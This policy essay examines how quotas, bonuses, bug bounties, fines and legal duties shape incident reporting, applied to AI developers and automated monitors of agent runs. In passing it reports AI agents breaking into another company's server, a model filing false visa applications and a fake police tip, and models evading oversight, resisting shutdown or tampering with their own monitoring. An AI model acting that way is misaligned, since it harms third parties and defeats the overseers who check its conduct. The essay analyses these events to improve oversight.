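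Construction companies often set quotas for near-miss reports. *Problems with safety observation reporting* (Oswald, Sherratt and Smith, 2018) gives the most detailed account. Oswald spent three years with the safety team of a British construction project worth more than £500 million, where anyone could fill in a card about a hazard, an unsafe act or good practice. The project set no official target, but the client took an interest in the numbers and managers began comparing sections of the site. In March 2013 the section heads started setting informal targets, and the number of cards jumped.

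Between then and July 2014 the site collected 3,956 cards, about 230 a month. Of these, 1,131 praised good practice. The rest mostly described problems anyone walking past could see, such as blocked access routes and missing protective equipment. One member of the safety team said they could have predicted the results "from day one". Processing the cards became a full-time job, and one worker complained that colleagues wrote a card instead of dealing with the danger in front of them.

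The timing of the jump is good evidence that targets increase the number of reports. The evidence that they made reports worse is weaker, because it comes largely from what workers and safety staff told a researcher on one site, with no comparison group and no test of whether accidents rose or fell. The site also didn't train anyone in what to report. Oswald and colleagues cite another construction study in which accident rates fell as workers identified more near misses, so a large number of reports isn't always a bad sign.

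The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 people, had a similar system. Shortly before the explosion, its owner, Transocean, had hired the consultancy Lloyd's Register to survey the safety culture on four rigs. The *New York Times* obtained the results and wrote that "many workers entered fake data to try to circumvent the system" (quoted in Behreandt, 2010). WSWS (2010), a socialist news site that drew on the same story, identifies the system as START and adds that only about half of the workers interviewed felt they could report a risky situation without reprisal. According to the trade publication Energy Voice, nearly 40% said the company investigated problems strictly to attribute blame.

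The workers' testimony reached the public through the press. It describes fear and distrust rather than a quota, so it supports only the narrower conclusion that people will falsify entries in a system they consider pointless. The official inquiries add little about the cards. An industry review of the Coast Guard's report, gCaptain's *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW*, criticizes the investigators for giving no details of START.

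### When more reports teach less

Suppose an AI company has no reporting quota, and its staff file 12 reports in a quarter. Four describe problems that could lead to a serious accident. The analysts have time to read 40 reports, so they read all 12 and find all four.

Management then sets a quota, and staff file 100 reports containing five precursors. The analysts can still read only 40 reports. If they choose them at random, they can expect to find two precursors (40 × 5/100). The quota has brought in one more precursor, but the analysts can expect to find only half as many as before.

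The company could hire more analysts. If they read *n* reports, they expect to find 5*n*/100 precursors, which exceeds four only when *n* is above 80. So the company has to more than double its reading time to find more precursors than it did without a quota. If the analysts read all 100, they find all five, but they spend 176 hours reading 88 extra reports, at two hours each, to find one extra precursor. This could be worthwhile if the precursor warns of a catastrophe, although the analysts might find more by spending those hours interviewing the people behind the first four.

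Triage can also reverse the result. Suppose an analyst skims all 100 reports in the time it takes to read ten in full, which leaves her time to read 30 in full. If she picks out 90% of the precursors and 25% of the other reports, she has about 28 to read, and the team finds 4.5 precursors on average. If she picks out 50% of the others instead, she has about 52 reports but can read only 30, and the team finds about 2.6 precursors on average. If she picks out less than 80% of the precursors, the team finds fewer than four on average, however well she screens out the other reports.

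An easier remedy is to ask staff to tick a box on any report they would have filed without the quota. Analysts read those 12 reports first and find four precursors. They then read 28 of the other 88, which contain one more precursor, so they can expect to find 4 + 28/88, or about 4.3, in total. This requires no skill at screening, and staff have little reason to tick the box dishonestly if it affects only the order of reading. But it works only if the quota doesn't change the original reports. If staff grow so tired of the forms that one of the four original precursors goes unreported, the expected total falls to about 3.3.

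*A study of experience feedback from reported unwanted occurrences* describes interviews at a large Norwegian builder that identified two main obstacles to learning. Workers under-reported, and the company did not analyse the reports it received or use them to improve safety. A quota might reduce under-reporting, but it would also add to the backlog of unanalysed reports.

### Does a quota remove the stigma?

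Quotas can reduce the stigma of reporting, which is a better argument for them than the number of reports they produce. If two engineers out of 20 file a report in a typical month, colleagues may wonder whether those two are careless or are making trouble. If all 20 have to file, colleagues learn nothing about an engineer from the fact that she filed. She can also tell an annoyed colleague that she had to report something.

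The argument is right about the act of filing, but the reports still differ in content. An engineer who admits that she left a machine connected will stand out among 19 colleagues who reported loose cables. A quota may even make her stand out more, because it adds so many harmless reports.

Events on the British construction site fit this objection. Despite the targets, a workers' safety representative said that people were afraid to hand cards to their supervisors, and another believed that supervisors threw the most critical ones away. Blame persisted even after reporting became routine. Of the cards about unsafe acts, 37% identified a person or company, sometimes by vehicle registration number, and a senior manager described some of these cards as attacks. People who must report something to meet a quota can easily choose a rival's mistake.

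This doesn't refute the argument, because paper cards on that site initially went through supervisors. A quota might work better if the reports went to a confidential recipient, and the safety team later installed a locked box for anonymous cards. Oswald and colleagues cite earlier research in which more workers volunteered observations when their managers made observations often, but Oswald and colleagues didn't see this effect in their own study.

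An AI company could require every engineer to return a short form each month and accept "nothing to report" as a complete answer. Everyone would file, so only the safety team would know which forms contained an admission. This would give engineers who report mistakes most of the protection a quota offers, without pushing others to file trivial reports to meet a target. It would probably help most in a new system, while reporting still feels unusual.

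### Bonuses for few accidents

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reviewed safety incentives after the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which had tied workers' bonuses to low rates of injury and illness. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) distinguishes rate-based programmes like this one from behaviour-based programmes, which reward actions such as suggesting a safety improvement.

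One of GAO's examples is a $100 bonus for each worker if nobody reports an injury all year. In a team of ten with this bonus, a worker who reports a sprained wrist loses $100 and costs her colleagues $900 in total, which they might resent. After that first report, the bonus is gone and nobody has a financial reason to hide the next injury. A cluster of reports late in the year could therefore reflect the loss of the bonus rather than a rise in injuries.

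Several of the more than 50 experts and officials whom GAO interviewed thought that rate-based bonuses may discourage reporting, especially of minor injuries that are easy to hide. GAO identified six American studies of safety incentives from 2001 to 2011, but they do not settle whether this happens. Two tested the effect on reporting and found none. Only one of those two concerned rate-based bonuses. That study asked nurses in two states how often people reported injuries at their workplaces, and the nurses may not have known. Three other studies linked incentives to lower injury rates, but those rates are calculated from reported injuries, so hiding injuries would lower them just as safer work would.

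GAO's experts attributed the gap partly to researchers' usual lack of access to medical records. Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti obtained such records for a 2008 study and compared them with the official injury logs of 38 construction contractors. Contractors with a poor safety climate, meaning that their workers thought management didn't take safety seriously, had left 81% of eligible injuries out of their logs, compared with 47% for contractors with a good climate. At those rates, if a contractor of each kind had 100 eligible injuries, the one with the poor climate would log 19 and the other 53, so the worse employer would look nearly three times as safe. The study did not test bonuses, but it shows that a bonus based on logged injuries could reward the contractor that leaves more of them out.

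Pransky and colleagues found a similar gap in a 1999 case study of three industrial sites. Fewer than 5% of workers had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, although about 30% had lost time or worked under restrictions because of one. Workers mentioned fear of reprisal and managers who had ignored earlier reports. Managers wanted to reach a goal of no reported injuries. The study also can't isolate the effect of any payment, but it suggests that a target of zero can discourage reporting even when no money is attached to it.

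Pressure can also come from customers. GAO estimated that, among manufacturers doing contract work, 38% of those whose potential customers had asked for their injury rates had rate-based bonuses, compared with 13% of those who had not been asked. Some of this difference may reflect size, since large manufacturers were much more likely to have such bonuses and may also be asked for their injury rates more often.

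OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, has changed its position on safety incentives more than the evidence has changed. In 2012 it favoured rewards for taking part in safety work, such as identifying hazards or investigating near misses. Insurance Journal's *Do Safety Incentives Discourage Reporting of Job Injuries?* (2012) lists OSHA's examples, including T-shirts for safety committee members. In 2016 OSHA issued a rule against retaliating for injury reports, and warned in its explanation that withholding a bonus because someone had reported an injury could count as retaliation. In 2018 it told inspectors that the rule did not ban bonuses for low injury rates. An employer would break the rule only if it acted to penalise someone for reporting, and could protect itself by also rewarding staff who identify hazards, or by checking whether staff felt free to report.

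The 2018 position allows for bonuses that do no harm, but it relies on employers noticing a problem that would not show up in their own figures. For an employer that wants information, the 2016 warning is the better guide, even though researchers have not measured the effect well. Employers could reward care without a rate-based bonus by using the same money to pay for reports of hazards.

### Payment per report

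Software companies have long offered bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report security flaws. Companies normally pay only for flaws they confirm. Whether this deters people from sending worthless reports depends on how much work a report takes.

Suppose a bounty pays $1,000 for a confirmed flaw and a bug hunter values her time at $50 an hour. She gains from submitting a report when

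chance of confirmation × $1,000 > hours spent × $50

If a report takes ten hours of careful work, a bug hunter needs a better than 50% chance of success to come out ahead. If an AI model writes a plausible report in six minutes, her time costs $5 and she needs only a 0.5% chance. At that success rate, the company receives 200 reports for every real flaw. If each report takes three hours to check, its staff spend 600 hours to find one flaw, and the bug hunter bears almost none of that cost.

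The curl project, whose free program for transferring data has perhaps 30 billion installations, ended its bug bounty in January 2026. The bounty had given people "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems, according to the project's notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *Daniel's week* (16 January 2026) that the team had received seven reports in one sixteen-hour period that month, and that some described real bugs but none described a vulnerability.

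The project had tried milder remedies first. According to a report on a talk by Stenberg in LWN, a free software news site, he added a form that required people to declare whether they had used AI. After three or four reports, they stopped admitting it. Bans didn't work well because people could open a new account the next day, but public shaming helped somewhat.

Reports fell substantially after curl stopped paying for them. But curl had moved its reporting to another website at the same time, and Stenberg (2026) wondered in *curl security moves again* whether the move explained part of the fall. In March the project returned to the old site, still without paying for reports. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that by late April reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Nearly all of them showed signs of AI use, most were very good, and the team was confirming 15–16%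 as vulnerabilities, slightly more than in 2024.

Payment alone may not explain the junk reports, since curl was paying for reports in 2024, when their quality was about as good as in April 2026. Paying probably did the most harm between those dates, when AI tools could easily write a convincing report but were still poor at finding real flaws. The tools then improved, and people kept reporting for free, perhaps to build a reputation or test the tools. Developers on many other free software projects told Stenberg that they saw the same trend, which also suggests a cause beyond curl's bounty.

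Good reports can also overload a team. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *The pressure* that by May curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. At a 15% confirmation rate, the team has to check six or seven reports for each vulnerability it confirms, and every vulnerability it had confirmed in the past few years was of low or medium severity. On one Thursday in May it received 18 reports in 24 hours, as many as it would have received in two months two years earlier (Stenberg, *Daniel's week*, 18 May 2026).

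A reporting system can end up receiving no reports if it exhausts the people who read them. In July the maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for the whole month. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) called this possibly their best decision in a long while. He thought it unlikely that attackers had gained an advantage, but acknowledged that nobody knew yet.

Requiring a deposit could make bad reports more expensive. If the company returned a $50 deposit only after confirming the flaw, the bug hunter using AI would need a success rate above about 5% to profit, ten times the old threshold. But honest people with little money might stay away. Stenberg's wish list includes gentler options, such as limits on how often someone can submit and a record of how their earlier reports turned out.

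Paying employees per report can also reward them for causing problems or leaving them unfixed. Outsiders usually find flaws that somebody else made, whereas an engineer who earns $200 for reporting a misconfigured test machine can misconfigure one herself. Few engineers would do so deliberately, but they might be slower to fix an underlying cause that keeps giving them problems to report.

### Recognition for useful reports

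Recognition avoids some of these problems because it comes after someone has analysed the report. An engineer who hopes for thanks has some reason to describe the event well rather than file extra reports to raise the count. The reward is also small, so engineers have little reason to fabricate a report for it.

The evidence for behaviour-based rewards is modest. One study in GAO's review found lower injury rates with behaviour-based rewards but not with rate-based ones. Another found that behaviour-based rewards had no effect on reporting, although it relied on workers' perceptions. In a case study, *Safety Rewards*, Oswald, Sherratt and Smith concluded that rewards can influence more than half of frontline workers, but help only if people consider the decisions fair.

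Rewarding reports can seem unfair when the most useful report is an admission of a mistake. If a company gives its monthly award to an engineer who reported leaving a machine connected, colleagues who did their jobs properly may feel cheated. Public praise also reveals who sent a confidential report. A company can partly avoid both problems by thanking the reporter privately and announcing only the repair, for example by telling staff that tests can no longer start while a machine has an open connection. Staff then see that reporting leads to changes without learning who reported.

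GAO's wider review suggests that such programmes matter less than how an employer treats safety in general. GAO found four studies on safety culture and the reporting of injuries or accidents, and three of them linked a good culture to more reporting. Most of these studies had unrepresentative samples, but their findings are consistent with what happened on the construction site, where cards and targets could not make up for distrust.

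### Quotas for engineering teams and automated monitors

A quota for engineers would probably work worse at an AI company than on a building site, because engineers can ask a model to write the required reports. curl's experience suggests these reports could look thorough and take hours to check. If a company still wants a quota, it should set a low one, such as one report a quarter, and make sure it can review more reports before raising the number.

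An automated monitor typically gives each agent run a suspicion score and raises an alert if the score passes a threshold. A quota might make people who fear blame less candid, but it doesn't change how the monitor scores runs. A manager who has to show a minimum number of alerts can still lower the threshold.

Suppose a company does 100,000 runs, of which 20 cross a boundary. At a high threshold, its monitor flags 80% of the crossings and 0.1% of the other runs, which produces about 116 alerts, including 16 real crossings. At a lower threshold, it flags 90% of the crossings and 1% of the other runs, which produces about 1,018 alerts, including 18 real crossings. If analysts can review only 200 alerts and pick them at random, they would find all 16 flagged crossings at the high threshold but only about three or four at the lower one.

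Analysts don't have to pick at random, though, because the monitor has ranked the runs, whereas human reports come unranked. If analysts start from the highest score, they will reach the original 116 alerts first and find at least 16 crossings under either threshold. A sensible rule for monitors is therefore to require a minimum number of reviews rather than alerts. Analysts would read the 200 most suspicious runs each week, however low the scores, so they would still have runs to examine in a quiet week.

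### Executive pay and league tables

Executives have more ways than engineers to change an incident count. A bonus for a low count pays the same whether fewer events happen or whether staff notice, recognise or report fewer of them. An executive could lower the count by making the agents safer, which is slow and expensive, or by cutting the monitoring budget. If staff notice 25% of events instead of 50%, the count halves but the company is just as dangerous.

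For 2010, the year of the Deepwater Horizon explosion, Transocean paid its executives bonuses that depended partly on injury statistics, and told shareholders that by those measures the year had been its best for safety. After public anger, the executives gave the safety part of their bonuses to a fund for the victims' families. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB, 2016) found that the company's bonuses gave too little weight to process safety, meaning the prevention of disasters such as blowouts and explosions. The explosion killed eleven people, but eleven deaths barely change an injury rate averaged over a large workforce. Similarly, a single catastrophic failure by an AI agent would hardly show in a count of thousands of minor ones.

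Paying executives for a high number of reports would be no better. On the British site, section heads set their own quotas once senior managers and the client began comparing numbers, even though nobody at the top had ordered any. A chief executive's target would probably turn into team quotas in the same way. Boards could instead tie pay to how quickly the company fixes the underlying problems that serious reports describe. Someone outside the executive's control would decide which reports are serious and whether the fixes worked. Executives could still argue over the classification, but they would gain nothing by discouraging reports that nobody has classified yet.

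Public league tables would extend the same pressure to whole companies. Developers that test heavily and search hard for problems would be at a disadvantage in a table that ranked AI developers by fewest incidents. Bonuses for low injury rates were about three times as common among manufacturers whose customers had asked for those rates, and an AI developer bidding for a bank's business would have a similar reason to keep its incident count low. Ranking companies by the number of reports they filed would reward them for padding their totals, and they might prefer to report one another's failures, as workers on the building site did.

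Some comparison between developers is still useful to customers and the public. A fairer table would give each company's number of incidents and agent runs, how it responded to the incidents, and how hard it searched for them. Search effort matters because a developer with few incidents may be either very safe or not looking, and readers can't tell which from its own reports.

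## Legal duties to report and penalties for silence

A developer can also keep its public incident count low by telling outsiders nothing. Lawmakers try to prevent this by requiring companies to report certain events and fining those that don't. The threat of a fine deters a company from staying silent only if it thinks the authorities might find out.

### What a fine adds to the company's choice

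Suppose an AI developer discovers that one of its agents broke into another company's server. If outsiders learn of this, the developer expects to lose an amount *D* through lawsuits and departing customers. Reporting makes that loss certain. If the developer keeps quiet, there is still a probability *q* that the event comes to light, and then the developer loses *D* and pays a fine *F* as well. Leaving aside the paperwork, reporting is cheaper when

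*q* × *F* > (1 − *q*) × *D*

The left-hand side is the expected penalty that the duty adds, and the right-hand side is what the developer can expect to save by keeping quiet.

If *D* is $20 million and the fine is $1 million, California's maximum for one violation, reporting is cheaper only if the developer thinks discovery is more than 95% likely. The European Union can fine developers of the most capable models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of $40 billion, that is $1.2 billion, which lowers the break-even probability to about 1.6%. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, so the actual break-even probabilities are higher in both cases.

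Confidentiality can also change the result. If the authority keeps the report secret, and the developer thinks its report has only a 5% chance of leading to the $20 million loss, reporting costs $1 million on average. With California's fine, silence still costs *q* × $21 million, because discovery brings both the loss and the fine. The break-even probability therefore falls from 95% to about 5%.

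A company that conceals an event may also face penalties under laws other than the reporting law. In 2016 hackers took data on 57 million Uber users and drivers. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and kept the breach secret for about a year, until a new chief executive disclosed it. The company later paid American states $148 million to settle their claims, and a jury convicted its former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation. An AI executive who remembers the case will probably worry about penalties like these as well as a $1 million fine.

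### Duties that nobody can check

Many AI events leave no trace outside the developer. If *q* is 1% and reporting makes the loss certain, the fine has to be 99 times the loss the company hopes to avoid, or nearly $2 billion in the example. Few legislatures would impose a fine that large for failing to file a report.

The duty still has some effect in that case. Some companies obey the law whether or not anyone checks, and an engineer who wants to report an event can tell a reluctant manager that the law requires it. But such a duty mainly affects companies that were already fairly willing to report.

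Legal duties to report have also had limited effect in American hospitals. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, found that American health care's reliance on voluntary reporting had left incidents unrecorded and produced data that analysts couldn't compare. States that made reporting compulsory did not do much better. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department estimated that 12% of the harmful events that Medicare patients suffered in hospital fell under a state reporting requirement, but that hospitals had reported only 1% of harmful events to the states, or about one in 12 of those they were required to report. The hospitals' own incident systems had missed most of the unreported events, so the staff responsible for reporting to the state probably never knew about them.

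A heavier fine would not have helped much, because a hospital can't report what it hasn't noticed. It could even encourage AI developers to monitor less, because the duty to report usually begins when a company discovers an event. A developer that cuts its monitoring will have fewer events to report and run little risk of a fine for withholding them.

### Crying wolf

Heavy fines can also produce too many reports. The best-known model of this comes from banking. Banks must tell the government about transactions that look like money laundering, and can be fined if they fail to. Előd Takáts, an economist, analysed the effects in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). His central argument has four steps:

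1. A bank examines a transaction and forms an estimate, *p*, of the probability that it is criminal. The bank can never be certain.
2. The bank decides whether to report the transaction. A report costs it *c*, mostly in staff time.
3. The government uses the reports to choose which transactions to investigate.
4. If a transaction that the bank didn't report turns out to be criminal, the bank pays a fine *F*. Nobody fines a bank for reporting an innocent customer.

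If *q* is the probability that an unreported crime comes to light, the bank reports when *p* × *q* × *F* > *c*, or

*p* > *c* / (*q* × *F*)

A larger fine leads the bank to file reports at a lower level of suspicion, so it files more of them and the average report is less likely to concern a crime.

The table illustrates this with invented numbers. A bank has 100 transactions that are each 50% likely to be criminal, 1,000 that are 5% likely and 10,000 that are 0.5% likely, so each group contains 50 crimes on average. Each report costs $200, and an unreported crime has a 10% chance of being discovered. The police can investigate 100 reports and can't tell which ones the bank found most suspicious.

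| Fine for a missed report | Reports filed | Crimes among them | Share of reports that concern a crime | Crimes found in 100 investigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 100 | 50 | 50% | 50 |
| $100,000 | 1,100 | 100 | 9% | 9 |
| $1 million | 11,100 | 150 | 1.4% | 1 or 2 |

Under the largest fine, the bank reports every transaction, so the government has a report on every crime but finds almost none of them. The bank also has little reason to examine its transactions carefully.

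Takáts suggests lowering the fines or charging banks a fee for each report. In the example, a $10,000 fee would lead the bank to report only the most suspicious transactions, even with a $1 million fine, because the expected fine is $50,000 for those transactions but $5,000 for the middle group.

American data fit the model. Congress tightened the rules in 2001 and regulators imposed larger fines, including $25 million on Riggs Bank in 2004. Banks filed about 163,000 reports in 2000 and about 567,000 in 2006. The agency that receives them complained of "defensive filing", and Takáts notes that money-laundering prosecutions fell during the period. But banks were also installing software that flags transactions automatically, which would have increased reports even without the fear of fines. Prosecutions may have fallen because the FBI moved agents to counter-terrorism after 2001. The data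 show that the number of reports and their usefulness can move in opposite directions, but they are weaker evidence that fines were the cause.

### When AI developers would cry wolf

Banks report their customers, whereas AI developers report themselves. A needless report costs a bank a few hundred dollars in staff time, but a developer that reports a break-in by an AI agent may lose customers and give a plaintiff a case. Under present laws, developers are therefore much more likely to stay silent than to file needless reports. Takáts's result would apply more directly to a law that required AI companies to report suspicious users.

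Companies can still report too many of their own incidents if each report is only a small burden. In May 2018 the EU began requiring companies to notify regulators of many personal-data breaches within 72 hours, with fines of up to €10 million or 2% of turnover for failing to do so. Within months the British data-protection regulator was getting about 500 calls a week on its breach line. About a third of these callers decided, after talking to its staff, that they had nothing to report.

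A similar flood of AI reports would require developers to be unsure which events qualify, to face large fines for omissions but none for needless reports, and to lose little by reporting. The recipient would also have to be bad at sorting the reports. Developers are already unsure, since few people can say with confidence when a model's behaviour shows "materially increased" risk. A duty to report near misses from millions of agent runs could create the other conditions, especially if an AI model wrote the reports.

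Protecting those who report encourages reporting, as a fine does. In the inequality above, halving the cost of a report, *c*, has exactly the same effect on the bank's threshold as doubling the fine. So lawmakers who give developers strong confidentiality and also threaten them with heavy fines should keep the list of reportable events short, or they will get thousands of reports about trivial events. Excess reports are easier to manage here than in banking because there are few frontier developers (those that build the most capable models), so an official can telephone a company and ask which of its reports matter.

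### Compulsory for severe events, voluntary for the rest

Many countries avoid the problem by requiring reports of severe events and only inviting reports of lesser ones. Dixon and Frase recommend this for AI, along with a third channel through which the public and journalists can report.

The split makes sense because penalties work better for severe events than for minor ones. Severe events usually have victims or witnesses, so the chance of discovery, *q*, is high and a fine has some deterrent effect. They are also rare and fairly easy to recognise, which limits needless reports. Minor events are numerous and easy to hide, so the authority depends on people's willingness to describe them, and threats do little to increase it. For AI, the difficulty is with events that are both severe and hidden, such as a model tampering with its own monitoring inside the company. A duty to report should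 cover such events, but fear of discovery won't make companies comply.

European aviation has the most developed split between mandatory and voluntary reporting. Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, requires pilots, controllers, mechanics and other staff to report events that may pose a significant risk and appear on a published list. They have 72 hours to tell their employer, which then has another 72 hours to tell the national authority. Anyone may report an unlisted event or a hazard through a separate voluntary channel.

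Both kinds of reporter get the same protection. The employer may not punish them for what they reported. The state may not bring proceedings over an inadvertent breach that it learned of only through the report, although national criminal law can override this. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct, or a serious disregard of an obvious risk combined with a profound failure to take the care the situation plainly required. Each employer must consult its staff and adopt written just culture rules.

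An air traffic controller who has let two aircraft get too close therefore faces a penalty for hiding it but usually none for reporting it. The duty to report gives her a reason to file, and the protection from penalties makes it safer for her to be candid.

There is less evidence for combining a duty to report with protection for people who report than the폴icy's popularity suggests. Denmark's 2001 law is the main precedent, and nobody can tell how much of the jump in reports came from the duty and how much from the protection. Air traffic controllers also work under radar and recorded radio, so they know someone else may notice a mistake. An engineer at an AI company has less reason to expect this, unless colleagues review the logs.

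AI law has copied only half of the European bargain. It requires developers to report incidents but doesn't guarantee that a prompt report will protect them or the engineer who made the mistake.

### What AI developers must report

The table compares the main duties of frontier model developers with two federal proposals. The White House's demand has no statutory basis, and the bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is not law.

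| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline for the first report | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A serious incident; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
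| California, SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable public authority such as the police | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
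| White House demand (October 2026) | Incidents involving a developer's models | Immediately | A process still being designed | None specified |
| Moran's bill | Listed capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents | Seven days after discovery | Secretary of Commerce | None announced |

Illinois has also passed a law, SB 315, that defines a critical safety incident as California does.

The EU AI Act has two channels for reporting incidents, Articles 55 and 73. Article 55 covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) explains that the code of practice fills in the details of this article. Companies choose whether to sign the code, but Article 55 binds them either way. Article 73 covers systems in high-risk uses such as hiring. It has formally applied since August 2026, but the EU has postponed the main requirements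 for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

The Act's own definition of a serious incident requires harm of a listed kind, but the code also gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model. This may be why OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face break-in, which California officials judged below their threshold. Notification doesn't guarantee a proper investigation, though, and GovAI points out that the EU does not require an independent external one.

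California requires every frontier developer to report incidents, but it can fine only those with annual revenue above $500 million. For these developers, the maximum fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, though a company that hides several incidents could pay several fines. Even so, the state is relying mostly on companies' respect for the law and fear of publicity.

The rules also limit who can read a report. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests, and the AI Act binds EU officials to confidentiality. According to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, Moran's bill would protect sensitive information but let the Commerce Department share reports with intelligence agencies and law enforcement. The bill would therefore do little to reassure a developer worried about prosecution.

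### Federal demands without a federal law

In September 2026 the broadcaster CNA reported that no federal law generally requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models if it has caused no concrete harm. But all 50 states require companies to notify people whose personal data leaks. Public companies must also tell investors about a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. This rule now covers Anthropic, which became a public company in November.

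In October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted visa applications and a false police tip, the president's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must report incidents immediately and repair the damage. It called this a national security duty, as the Polish broadcaster RMF reported in *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. Its statement, quoted by Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, said that a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated". But the task force named no sanctions and no way to check compliance, as UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* noted.

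At its first formal meeting, a few days later, the task force asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, to design a process for reporting incidents to federal officials. Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, then said it was still considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. President Trump created the task force on 4 October and gave it 120 days to make recommendations, so they are due around the start of February 2027.

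The demand meant that a developer deciding whether to report had to consider a penalty of unknown size. That penalty isn't zero, because the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misleads people about the safety of its products, and a large developer has many reasons to stay on good terms with the government. But a company can't easily plan around an unspecified threat, and its lawyers may advise it to say little until the rules are clear.

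By November the administration was offering relief as well as making threats. At a meeting on 12 November, Michael reported progress on national standards for incident reports from AI developers, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Accounts differ on who would get the relief. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Egyptian report based on Bloomberg's, describes a request that agencies limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months so that AI companies report serious ones. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes leniency for companies whose defences have been overwhelmed by AI-driven attacks. Relief for those companies would give a developer no new reason to report incidents caused by its own agent.

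A separate voluntary agreement could make unreported incidents more likely to be discovered. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes an accord, signed by six technology companies in September, that includes third-party audits and evaluations. The companies have since promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and a compliance review committee is due to meet by 31 January 2027, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* An auditor who reads a company's incident records can find events the company never reported, but the accord is not legally binding.

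Congress has two main proposals. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) dates Moran's bill to 25 June. The bill would require developers to report attempts by a model to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, theft of a model's weights, and evidence that a model can speed up the development of more powerful ones. Several of these are capabilities, so a developer would sometimes have to report a hazard before any incident occurs. The Commerce Department would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious cases within 48 hours. Without a penalty, though, mainly companies already willing to report would comply.

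The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would also require incident reports and reviews by independent organisations. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that it grew out of a draft that would override, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models. One sponsor's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal. Under a single national rule, developers would not have to file several forms and meet several deadlines for the same event. But if Congress overrode the state laws and adopted weaker penalties or a narrower reporting trigger, developers would have less reason to report than they do now. Democratic victories in the November midterm elections have made some safety law more likely, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, but its contents are not settled.

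### Deadlines and staged reports

A short reporting deadline lets an authority warn others before the same thing happens to them. It also produces incomplete reports, because the people who understand the event are still trying to stop it. In the Hugging Face case, METR's account of how hundreds of agents had communicated and joined the attack appeared more than a month after OpenAI traced the break-in to its own test. OpenAI could have reported within 72 hours that its agents had broken into another company, but it could not have explained why they did so.

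Staged reporting deals with this by leaving the causes for later reports. The first report covers what happened, when, who may be affected and whether it has stopped. Under the EU's code of practice, a developer must update its first report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days after that. European aviation companies that find an actual or potential risk must send preliminary results within 30 days and should normally finish within three months. Moran's bill also provides for a first report and later supplements.

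A company's first report of an incident will contain mistakes. If an authority can fine the company for an honest error that it later corrects, lawyers will remove everything uncertain from the report, including the guesses that might help another developer most. A better rule would penalise late notice and failure to correct errors, and allow the company to label its early conclusions as provisional. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether a plaintiff could use those conclusions in court.

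The federal practices for testing AI agents are less helpful on timing. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes five stages of work, with reporting last, after recovery. That order suits a full account of the causes, but a company that also waited until then to give first notice would warn others too late.

Lawmakers must also choose when the reporting period begins. The investor rule gives a company four business days from its decision that an incident is material, so a company that takes a month to decide can report after five weeks and still meet the deadline. Securities rules forbid unreasonable delay in deciding, but lawyers can argue about what is reasonable. Starting the period when staff first have good reason to suspect a reportable event leaves less room for delay. This will produce some false alarms, which the company can withdraw in its second report.

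A reporting deadline doesn't help until someone notices the event. Hoefer distinguishes between when an event happens, when it is detected, and when those affected are notified. The false tip reached the Philadelphia police in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police were notified in early October. Detection took about ten weeks, and notification took perhaps two more. A 72-hour deadline could have shortened only the second period.

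Late detection also threatens the final report, because investigators need logs that may have been deleted by then. The AI Act requires companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this may be too short for an attack that builds up slowly. Anthropic's model submitted its first visa application in May, and the company found the problem in late September. If the company had found it two months later and kept logs for only six months, the logs of that first application would have been gone.

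## Finding out what was not reported

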